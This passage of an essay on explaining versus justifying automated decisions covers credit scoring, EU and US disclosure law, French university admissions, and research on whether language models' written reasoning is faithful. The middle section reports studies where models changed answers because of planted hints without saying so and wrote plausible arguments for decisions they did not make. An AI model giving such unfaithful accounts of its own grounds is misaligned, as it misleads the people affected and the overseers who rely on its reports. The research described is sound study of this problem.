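As it stands, that objection goes too far. If 80 of every 100 people who score 0.8 go on to default, the applicant's score of 0.8 is evidence about her, just as a blood test is evidence about one patient. But the manager would have the same reason for refusing all 100, whatever produced their scores. One may have two recent defaults, while another has a clean record but a clerk has entered someone else's defaults in her file. The score is a reason to refuse each of them, and neither can respond to it from what she knows about her own life. The bank owes them something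 more specific if the right is meant to help them contest the decision.

One remedy is to stop using the model to make the decision. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues against using AI to largely replace decision-making and leaving people to check the outputs. It accepts other uses of AI, even opaque systems in high-risk decisions, as long as people can still explain the decisions. A bank might have its staff decide each application on stated grounds and use a model only to select files for a second review. The staff member would then have reasons about the applicant, and the model's score would explain only why a colleague reviewed the file. Staff can be slow, inconsistent and prejudiced, so the bank would need evidence that their decisions were good enough to justify the change.

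A bank can also review an automatic refusal after making it. It could rerun the model with different entries, learn that the applicant's second default made the difference, and ask a manager whether that default should count against her. If the manager hears about the illness and still refuses, the bank has a reason that concerns this applicant. But the bank acquired that reason after the original refusal, so an honest letter would describe the manager's refusal as a new decision and would not use the manager's reason to explain the first. The Securities and Exchange Commission similarly had to reconsider its order before it could rely on a better ground.

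## Language models that write reasons for their own answers

A language model can produce a decision and an argument for it in the same reply. Suppose Nadia applies to rent a flat for £660 a month, and the letting agency has a language model assess her file. The model replies that the agency should refuse her because the rent would take 55 per cent of her monthly income of £1,200. The file also contains a note from a branch manager who would turn her down. The reply doesn't mention the note, and Nadia doesn't know it exists. She can check the arithmetic, but that won't tell her whether the rent affected the answer.

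Researchers study this problem by adding their own notes to a model's input. They call a written reason faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Most examine the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. Many use reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that an answer attributed to an expert, or a pattern in the positions of earlier correct answers, could sway a language model without being mentioned in its chain of thought. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in a similar way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In these tests, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. For example, the model might answer B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The researchers then ask again, adding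 that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer, and they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges this. The model fails the test if it works through the chemistry and arrives at C without mentioning the professor.

When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than the others, so a detailed explanation was not evidence that the model had disclosed the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that rewarding models for good results made them acknowledge hints more often at first, but the rate soon levelled off.

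Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of those runs. This rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

This looks like rapid progress, but DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the standard for an acknowledgment was probably looser. In another test, by Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, the same model described the hint's influence 59 per cent of the time. (A DeepSeek model without the reasoning training managed 7 per cent.)

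Young also marked the same texts in two ways. In the looser method, any chain of thought with telltale phrases about the hint was accepted, and a panel of three models judged the rest. In the stricter one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it.

| Hint | Acknowledged, stricter method | Acknowledged, looser method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
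| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods differ most in the case of the professor's opinion. Many chains of thought apparently mention his opinion but present the answer as if it had been reached independently. Similarly, the reply to Nadia could have mentioned the manager's view but explained the decision entirely by her income. That reply would at least tell her that the note exists.

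Some of the apparent failures to acknowledge a hint may be cases where the hint had no influence, because Young ran each version once and counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. If 6 per cent of answers would have changed on a second run anyway, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, about 7 per cent of the supposed effects would be due to chance.

Nadia would normally receive only the final reply, not the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer and searched both texts for words connected with the hint. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 replies contained them. The method is crude, since one of the words, "consistent", can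 appear in any argument. But false matches would increase the number of replies that seem to mention the hint, so they can't explain why so few did.

Models also write unfaithful reasoning when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different arguments. The agency's model would do this if it answered "yes" when asked whether Nadia earns more than another applicant, and "yes" again when asked whether she earns less.

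### Whether the written steps do any work

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model, and estimates that 21.7 per cent of 1,000 recent papers on the subject rely on it for that purpose. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to drawing such conclusions from hint tests, because reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. For example, the manager's note might have led the model to look harder for weaknesses in Nadia's file, and the model might then have decided on the basis of the rent.

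Researchers took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had influenced it. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of their experiments on small models, and in 60 per cent in one. They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

Their other evidence is less helpful to Nadia, who gets only one letter. When they let a small Gemma model answer 16 times, the chance that at least one chain of thought would mention the professor was close to 90 per cent. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning him, the chance for a single attempt would be only about 13 per cent, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is roughly 0.9. For hints hidden in the question's data, extra attempts hardly helped, which suggests that brevity alone doesn't explain those omissions.

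The research of 2026 has not settled on a general rate of faithfulness, and there may not be one. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that written reasoning affects the answer more when a problem requires more computation and when developers have trained the model to reason, while larger models without that training tend to bypass what they write. In a small study of multiple-choice questions described in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10 per cent of steps made a difference individually, and removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. (Steps that are dispensable one at a time may still matter together, like two witnesses who tell the same story.)

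*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares faithfulness tests that alter a model's written reasoning with those that remove the corresponding knowledge from the model. Training a model to do better on one kind of test affects its results on the other, but the size of the effect depends on which kind it was trained on. A developer's claim that its model is "faithful" therefore means little unless the developer names the test.

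### What a model can report about itself

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for the information a model can report. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the model's activations that makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to produce that word now or later. Typically about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once, and the researchers call the set of such combinations the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

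They compare the J-space to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the brain for report and reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

In some tasks, a model can report the information that produces its answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" is active in the J-space although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Such swaps redirected this model's answer in 70 per cent of trials.

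Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model a text with lines of similar length and had it continue. It broke its own lines at about the right width, though no number appeared in the J-space. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines when continuing the text.

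This bears on whether a model has access to its own grounds. The model's report of 46 was good, but it had brought the number into the J-space to answer the question. When it wrote, it used the line length by another route. Likewise, when someone asks the letting agency's model for a reason, it could retrieve a true fact about Nadia's rent even if something else produced the refusal.

The finding doesn't rule out that models can sometimes report the grounds for their answers. If the 55 per cent had worked like "spider", the model could have reported what led to its answer. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space. Suppressing it badly damaged multi-step reasoning but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions or on classifying a text as positive or negative, and assessing a rental file could resemble either kind of task.

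Other studies of introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, give mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. People also have trouble with introspection. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

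In an experiment close to Nadia's question, researchers trained GPT-4o to choose things like condos and refrigerators for 100 imaginary people, each with hidden weights on five attributes, and tested whether the model could report the weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites this as evidence that training can improve such reports. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the weights are stable traits, and reporting them is different from reporting the computation behind one choice. In that paper's own tests, a simple linear formula applied to the inputs did as well as the model, so good reports need not come from introspection.

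Training can even produce reports that are accurate but aren't based on the real cause. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found this with ordinary training on a controlled task, and fixed it by altering the model's internal signals during training. Nobody has shown that the fix works for something as complicated as a rental file.

### What each kind of reason is worth to Nadia

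The sentence about the rent might have caused the refusal, in which case Nadia can use it to work out what to dispute. If the agency used an old payslip and she now earns £2,000, the rent would take only 33 per cent of her income, and correcting the figure should change the answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with what they write, describes a similar test, in which one changes the factor given as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The agency could do this in a minute, but the test wouldn't rule out the possibility that the note tipped a borderline case.

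A faithful reason can also be a terrible one, such as Nadia's foreign surname, and then it gives her an excellent ground for complaint.

Alternatively, the model may have composed the argument afterwards, and the argument may still be sound. Suppose the note settled the matter, but the agency has a defensible rule that rent should not exceed 40 per cent of a tenant's income. Nadia is over the limit, and whatever produced the refusal, this counts in favour of it, because tenants who can't afford their rent fall into debt. For the rent to be the *model's* reason, it would at least have to have influenced the answer, and here the model would have refused her at any rent. (Most accounts of acting for a reason require more than influence.)

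Such an argument has some value to Nadia because it suggests that a fair agency with the same rule would also refuse her, and that she should look for a flat at £480 or less. But if she refutes it with her new payslip, the note may still lead to a refusal. If an employee checked the argument and refused her because of it, as Justifiable AI would have people do, the rent would become that employee's reason for the refusal.

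A reader with the file and the agency's rules can check whether an argument is sound, but needs an experiment to find out whether it caused the model's answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* makes this point about medical checklists, which can be used to check what a text states but not why the model stated it.

Finally, the written reason may be unsound and also not the cause of the decision. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives examples of bad reasoning from a small model. In one, the model praised an option for "elegantly connecting the hidden variables", although the question gave no logical link between meat prices and the other goods. If Nadia uses her appeal to answer a reason like this, she is worse off than if she had been given no reason. A bad reason doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, since there could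 be a good one that nobody has written down.

Hint experiments mostly produce unsound arguments, because Young's hints always pointed to an answer marked wrong, and no sound argument leads to a wrong answer. They therefore reveal little about how often models write sound arguments that played no part in the decision. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is more informative. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The model argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases. These arguments could not explain the choice, because the researchers had made it, but some may have been good. When the researchers started the reply with a factual error or an obviously mistaken claim about someone else's preference, the model argued for it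 only 3 per cent of the time. There is no agreed figure for exactly how much of her income Nadia may spend on rent, so a model could probably write a plausible argument for whichever decision it was given.

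## What the law requires after an automated credit refusal

If a lender's model can write a plausible argument for whichever decision it reaches, it matters a great deal whether the law would accept that argument as an answer. The closest thing to a European ruling on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a phone contract for 10 euros a month.

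A mobile phone operator turned down a customer, known in the judgment as CK, because a credit agency's automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness too low. She complained to Austria's data protection authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by purely automated means. The authority ordered the agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to provide this information. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that anything it had not already disclosed was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

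By then the agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. The agency gave her no more information after losing in court, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she already had enough.

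She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. He listed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data counted the same (for example, if everyone aged 30 to 39 got the same value). He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this she could demand, and whether trade secrecy was a defence.

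### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU held that CK can require the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. She must be able to tell which of her data the agency used, and the agency can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough. They added that the agency must explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score it sent her.

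The words "actually applied" make this a right to a causal explanation. Suppose the agency marked CK down because several of her neighbours had left bills unpaid. If it told her so clearly, it would have fulfilled this duty, even if the practice was indefensible. If it instead told her that her income was too low, without ever having looked at her income, it would have breached the duty, even if she did earn too little and that would have justified the refusal.

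The court is still describing a causal explanation, even where its language sounds more like justification. The judges refer to "principles", to the "rationale" behind a decision and to the need to understand "the reasons which led to" it. ("Principles" comes partly from the Polish version of the regulation, which they compared with several others.) These are the principles and reasons the agency actually used, good or bad, so an honest account of them explains what caused the decision.

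Justification matters here because the judges held that people need this information mainly to give their view of an automated decision and contest it. CK could hardly contest the use of her neighbours' debts without pointing to a norm that it violates. She would have to find that norm elsewhere, in discrimination law or in the GDPR's requirement that companies process data fairly. The ruling entitles her to learn how the agency assessed her but doesn't oblige the agency to justify its method. On Vredenburgh's account of informed self-advocacy, she needs both the explanation and the justification.

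A counterfactual could give CK less than half of the explanation. The agency could choose a harmless one, as Huang and Grote warned, and tell her only that she would have passed if she had been ten years older. That would be accurate but would not mention the neighbours. The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide whether such an answer would be enough in her case.

The CJEU was firmer about trade secrets. A company that claims one must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In Eric Loomis's case, the Wisconsin justices ruled on a risk score without learning how the company had calculated it, whereas under the EU procedure a court or data protection authority would at least have seen the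 weights.

### Four reasons on an American notice

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to a consumer to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and more than four are unlikely to help.

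The commentary also states that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

This too is a duty to give a causal explanation, though a much less detailed one than CK requires. It strictly excludes plausible reasons that were not the actual ones, as a banker's question in the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows. A man who was not a permanent resident applied for a mortgage with a strong credit score, a stable job and a steady income. The bank refused him because it doubted that the income would continue, and asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal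 replied that it could not, because his current income was sufficient. The bank also should not cite "immigration status" if that was not the actual reason. The journal suggested something like "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

That wording is accurate, but it leaves out what the applicant most needs to know. His job was stable, so the bank's doubt about his future income presumably came from his residence status. If he knew that, he could send the bank evidence that his permit was about to be renewed. If the bank tells him only that his income may not continue, he might send a letter from his employer, which wouldn't address his residence status. The bank doesn't have to explain why his future income seemed uncertain.

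When a lender uses a scoring system, the commentary allows more than one way to choose the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 50 and the applicant has 36 points.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
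| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Repayment record | 15 | 19 | 27 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Age of automobile | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 36 | 51 | 60 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, she falls furthest behind on income (8 points) and repayment record (4). Compared with everyone, she falls furthest behind on repayment record (12) and length of residence (7). A lender that gives two reasons might therefore mention her income or leave it out, depending on which comparison it uses. Both lists are true, but the notice need not tell her which comparison the lender used. The first is probably more useful to her, since she wants to know what separates her from people who got the loan.

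### The status of the guidance on algorithms

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The second covered the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms, which lenders using AI often could not rely on, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). For instance, if a model turned someone down because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not be enough.

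Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the dozens of documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the regulation or the commentary, so a lender must still name the factors its model actually scored. The bureau may since have returned to the subject. A trade magazine article, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), reported in July that the bureau had told lenders that machine learning does not relieve them of their disclosure duties.

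Some states go further in requiring banks to disclose data. A Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and to give them a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It would greatly help someone whose file contained another person's defaults, but a customer whose file was correct would get a longer list of factors and still not be told why they counted.

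### What a listed factor leaves open

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas examined this gap in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They separate two problems with machine-learned rules. A rule may be *inscrutable*, meaning too complicated for anyone to follow, or *nonintuitive*, meaning that people can follow it but can't see why its factors should predict anything. Most research on explanation addresses inscrutability. A notice that cites "age of automobile" is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why a car's age should predict whether the applicant will repay a loan.

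They argue that we usually get from a description of a rule to a judgement of it by intuition. An applicant who reads "income too low for the amount requested" fills in the rest for herself: people with little money left over each month tend to miss payments, and it seems fair to take account of that. With the car she has nothing to fill in. Perhaps old cars break down and the repairs eat into loan payments, or perhaps old cars are simply more common in poor districts. The first story might justify the factor, while the second suggests that the lender is penalising people for where they live. The notice is equally true in both cases. (It isn't much use as advice either. She could borrow money for a newer car.)

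Intuition isn't a reliable test. People may accept a familiar factor that works badly and reject a strange one that predicts very well, and machine learning is used partly to find relationships nobody had thought of. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model and why they made their choices. Much of that record would be causal, but it would also include people's reasons for using a factor, which critics could assess.

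Until this year, American credit law sometimes required a lender to justify a factor it used. Under the "effects test", a rule that did not mention race or sex could still be unlawful if it harmed one group much more than another. The lender could keep the rule if it served a legitimate business need that a less harmful rule would not meet as well. The lender had to justify the rule only when someone could show the unequal effect, and the justification concerned the rule rather than the individual applicant.

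The CFPB removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B in April 2026. The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits a neutral factor only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The change took effect on 21 July, and opponents have asked a federal court in Washington to overturn it, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

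If the rule stands, an applicant who suspects that car age is a proxy for race has to prove what somebody intended. She would need a much fuller causal account than before, including who chose the factor and why, but the notice still gives her only three words of explanation.

### Two newer European rights

Under Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review. As adopted, the Directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so in early October borrowers could not yet rely on them.

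The Directive's new right is easier to claim than CK's right under the GDPR. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, although the CJEU ruled in *SCHUFA* in 2023 that an agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Directive requires only that the assessment involved automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision.

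Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that assess consumers' creditworthiness. It is unclear when this right begins. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but this year's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed, so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been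 published* describes the new date more broadly, as the date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services.

Article 86 may not apply to credit, because it applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the right elsewhere. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that the Directive therefore displaces it for credit scoring. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans. But the Directive doesn't cover mortgages, so Article 86 could still matter to a mortgage applicant whose file an employee reviewed, since she may have no right under the GDPR either.

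### Górski's case for reading the Directive as a duty to justify

Górski argues that the "explanation" in Article 18(8) has to include a justification. His main complaint is that technical explanations don't help consumers. In his earlier studies, lawyers who saw the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP were unsure how to interpret it, and tax lawyers found it nothing like the arguments they normally work with. He thinks a bank that sends such output to a borrower formally complies with the law but leaves her no better able to protect her interests, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

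Górski compares the bank to a court. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from these to the verdict, not to report every thought she had while deciding. A Polish judge can't simply write that an expert witness decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a score from an agency should not be able to say simply that the score decided the application. It should connect the facts of the application to the relevant legal and contractual rules.

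He also relies on the wording of the Article, which requires the lender to explain the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. A description of the algorithm therefore can't be enough. Under guidelines on the similar wording of the GDPR, companies should explain *why* they consider certain kinds of data pertinent.

I find the conclusion more attractive than the argument. SHAP values confuse people, which makes them a poor way to present a causal explanation, but there are better ways, such as "You would have got the loan with one default fewer", which is causal, clear and useful. The CJEU had already ruled out bare formulas in CK's case, which Górski does not cite. The effects of the processing on the decision are also causal facts. The comparison with a court has the same weakness as the one Babic and colleagues drew, since judges present their reasons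 as their own.

One of his precedents supports the same conclusion. He credits Berlin's data protection authority with being the first to require a justification for automated decisions. In 2023 it fined a bank 300,000 euros for refusing a credit card to a man with a good credit score and a high income and then sending him only general remarks about scoring. Although the authority used the language of justification, it was asking for causes, since it wanted the bank to tell the man which data, factors and criteria had led to his own rejection.

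The guidelines are his best evidence, because explaining why data are pertinent means giving reasons to use them. Article 18(3) of the Directive seems to me to support him better than Article 18(8) does. It requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan, and a factor can fail to meet that standard. If a borrower learned from the lender's explanation that it had counted the age of her car, she could ask why that was necessary for a loan of 800 euros, and the lender would have to argue that it was.

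### Proposals to make justification the duty

Others would change the law rather than reinterpret it. In *Explanation < Justification* (2019), Talia Gillis and Josh Simons argue that the long debate over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation should have started by asking who has to justify what to whom, and only then which explanations that requires. They think the law relies too heavily on individuals complaining about their own data, and they want institutions to be accountable for how they design and use their systems.

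This would have spared CK a great deal of work. She needed a complaint and two rounds of litigation to reach the CJEU over a contract worth 120 euros a year, and few people would go that far. If the agency had to defend its scoring method to a regulator, everyone it scored would benefit, whether or not they complained. But a regulator that approved the method might never learn that the agency had sent CK one result and the operator another. Gillis and Simons don't reject explanations, and an individual right to an explanation would still be needed to catch mistakes like this.

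In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law gives people far more control over the data they provide than over what companies infer from it. They trace this partly to rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In a 2014 case, for example, applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files, but the court held that the analysis was not personal data, so the right of access did not cover it.

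Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify and yet feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to show

- why the data are an acceptable basis for it,
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this kind of decision, and
- that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

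A person could later challenge an inference as unreasonable. If CK's agency had used her neighbours' debts, it would have had to justify both judging people by their neighbours and using the resulting forecast to decide who gets a cheap phone contract. Showing that the forecast was statistically sound would satisfy only the third requirement.

Because the company has to give its justification in advance, it can't invent a new one for each complaint. It could still defend a factor with a contrived reason, as Wilbur Ross did with his census question. CK also could not be sure that the agency had followed the method it defended, so the right would work best alongside the one she won. Under the CJEU's ruling, the agency would have to tell her what it did with her data, and Wachter and Mittelstadt's right would also require it to justify using data that way.

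One objection to justifying every refusal individually is the cost. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and an employee spends half an hour on each justification, the work takes 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff. Borrowers would probably pay for those staff through higher interest. Defending each factor once, before the lender uses it, is far cheaper, and the lender could write individual justifications only for people who ask for a review.

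Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to justification than to explanation. A lender can argue that car age is a fair factor without publishing how many points it is worth. Rivals might still learn which factors the lender uses, and some applicants might try to exploit them, but American lenders have had to name their principal factors for decades. If a justification depends on a secret, the lender can show the secret to a court under the procedure in CK's case.

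Freedom of contract is a more fundamental objection. A shop doesn't normally have to justify turning a customer away, and a phone operator might argue that it shouldn't have to either. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right they propose would have to be balanced against the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The objection has some force when a customer can easily go elsewhere, but much less when most operators buy scores from the same agency, because one unreasonable inference could then keep CK from getting a phone contract anywhere.

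## What rejected applicants to French universities accept as a justification

A law that required every institution to justify its refusals would still have to specify whether a justification must convince the person who receives it. Allouch and Espagno-Abadie (2024), in *Comment j'ai traîné mon université en justice* ("How I took my university to court"), begin with Étienne, who had a science baccalaureate with honours and wanted to study law. In September 2022 he still had no place on the course he had chosen. When they asked him which rights he wanted to assert, he hesitated, then named the right to continue his studies and "to have my merit recognised".

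Étienne had applied through Parcoursup, the national platform that handles nearly all applications to French higher education. In 2026, 1,046,000 people used it, including 660,000 school pupils, according to Parcoursup (2026). It replaced APB, a platform that often drew lots when popular courses such as law and psychology had too many equally good candidates. France's highest administrative court found in December 2017 that these lotteries had no legal basis, and Parcoursup began in 2018.

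### From a school record to a refusal

*Mission flash sur Parcoursup* (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026), a review for the National Assembly, describes how Parcoursup admissions work. Applicants list the courses they want without ranking them. Each course's committee then ranks its candidates by criteria it has chosen, usually with the help of a "local algorithm" that does some of the sorting. The platform adjusts each list slightly to meet quotas for scholarship holders and local candidates, then sends offers from the top. Applicants can accept an offer, hold it while they wait for a better one, or decline it, in which case the place goes to the next person on the list.

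Suppose the law course has 300 places and its committee ranks Étienne 1,140th. The quota for scholarship holders moves ten of them ahead of him, so he is 1,150th on the final list. If 820 of the first 1,120 applicants choose other courses, the last offer goes to the 1,120th and Étienne misses a place by 30 ranks.

Tajouri and colleagues trace the matching to a method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It is designed to produce a stable result, in which no applicant and course would both prefer each other to what they got. For Étienne, this means nobody below him on the final list took a place he wanted. This counts in the procedure's favour, but how much depends on how sound the list is.

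The national algorithm's code is public, but Courbon and Gumbs found that the committees' own methods are much harder to discover and often go beyond the criteria shown on the platform. These methods involve choices about how to measure merit. For example, Courbon and Gumbs suggest offering committees a formula that compares each pupil's marks with the class average. If Étienne averaged 14 out of 20 in a class that averaged 10, and a rival averaged 15 in a class that averaged 13, the rival has better marks, but Étienne is further above his class average (4 points against 2), so a committee could justify ranking either of them first on merit.

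### Two routes of appeal

An applicant whom every course has refused can appeal to a regional commission under the head of the local education administration. Tajouri and colleagues put the number at around 23,000 appeals a year. The commission looks for a place the applicant could take and usually finds one. Of the 22,000 candidates it helped in 2025, only 38 school pupils still had no place at the end of September, according to a presentation by Lycée Sévigné (2026), a school in Brittany. But if the commission finds Étienne a place on another course, he still doesn't learn why the law course turned him down.

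The other route is to write to the head of the course or the president of the university and ask for admission or for the reasons for the refusal. A single department can receive 500 to 1,000 such appeals a year, and some universities answer with form letters. At master's level, Allouch and Espagno-Abadie found that staff sometimes fill empty places with applicants who have appealed. An applicant who wins may therefore believe that her argument persuaded someone when the course was just short of students.

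Few rejected applicants go to court. Allouch and Espagno-Abadie found 173 first-instance judgments on university admissions from 2016 to 2023, of which applicants lost 110. Only ten concerned Parcoursup. Applicants who don't sue may still be unhappy with the decision. An essay in La Vie des idées (2026) describes most resistance to admissions decisions as discreet, such as complaints to friends and relatives, and cites a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents reported anxiety.

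### Four kinds of answer

Tajouri and colleagues sort the answers an institution can give into four models, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman. Each model can serve to explain a decision or to justify it. Applied to Étienne, they come out roughly like this:

| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | How offers moved down the list | The matching method meets scientific standards |
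| Norm-oriented | Which legal or moral norms the designers followed | The refusal complies with a norm, whether or not the designers had it in mind |
| Expressive | Which values the designers' choices expressed | The refusal reflects values Étienne shares |
| Communicative | A discussion that helps him understand the system | A discussion that tests whether the refusal was legitimate |

The second row shows how easily an institution can confuse explaining a decision with justifying it. A ministry that lists the laws its designers followed has explained part of the design. To justify rejecting Étienne, it needs a norm that he also accepts, which may be one the designers never considered.

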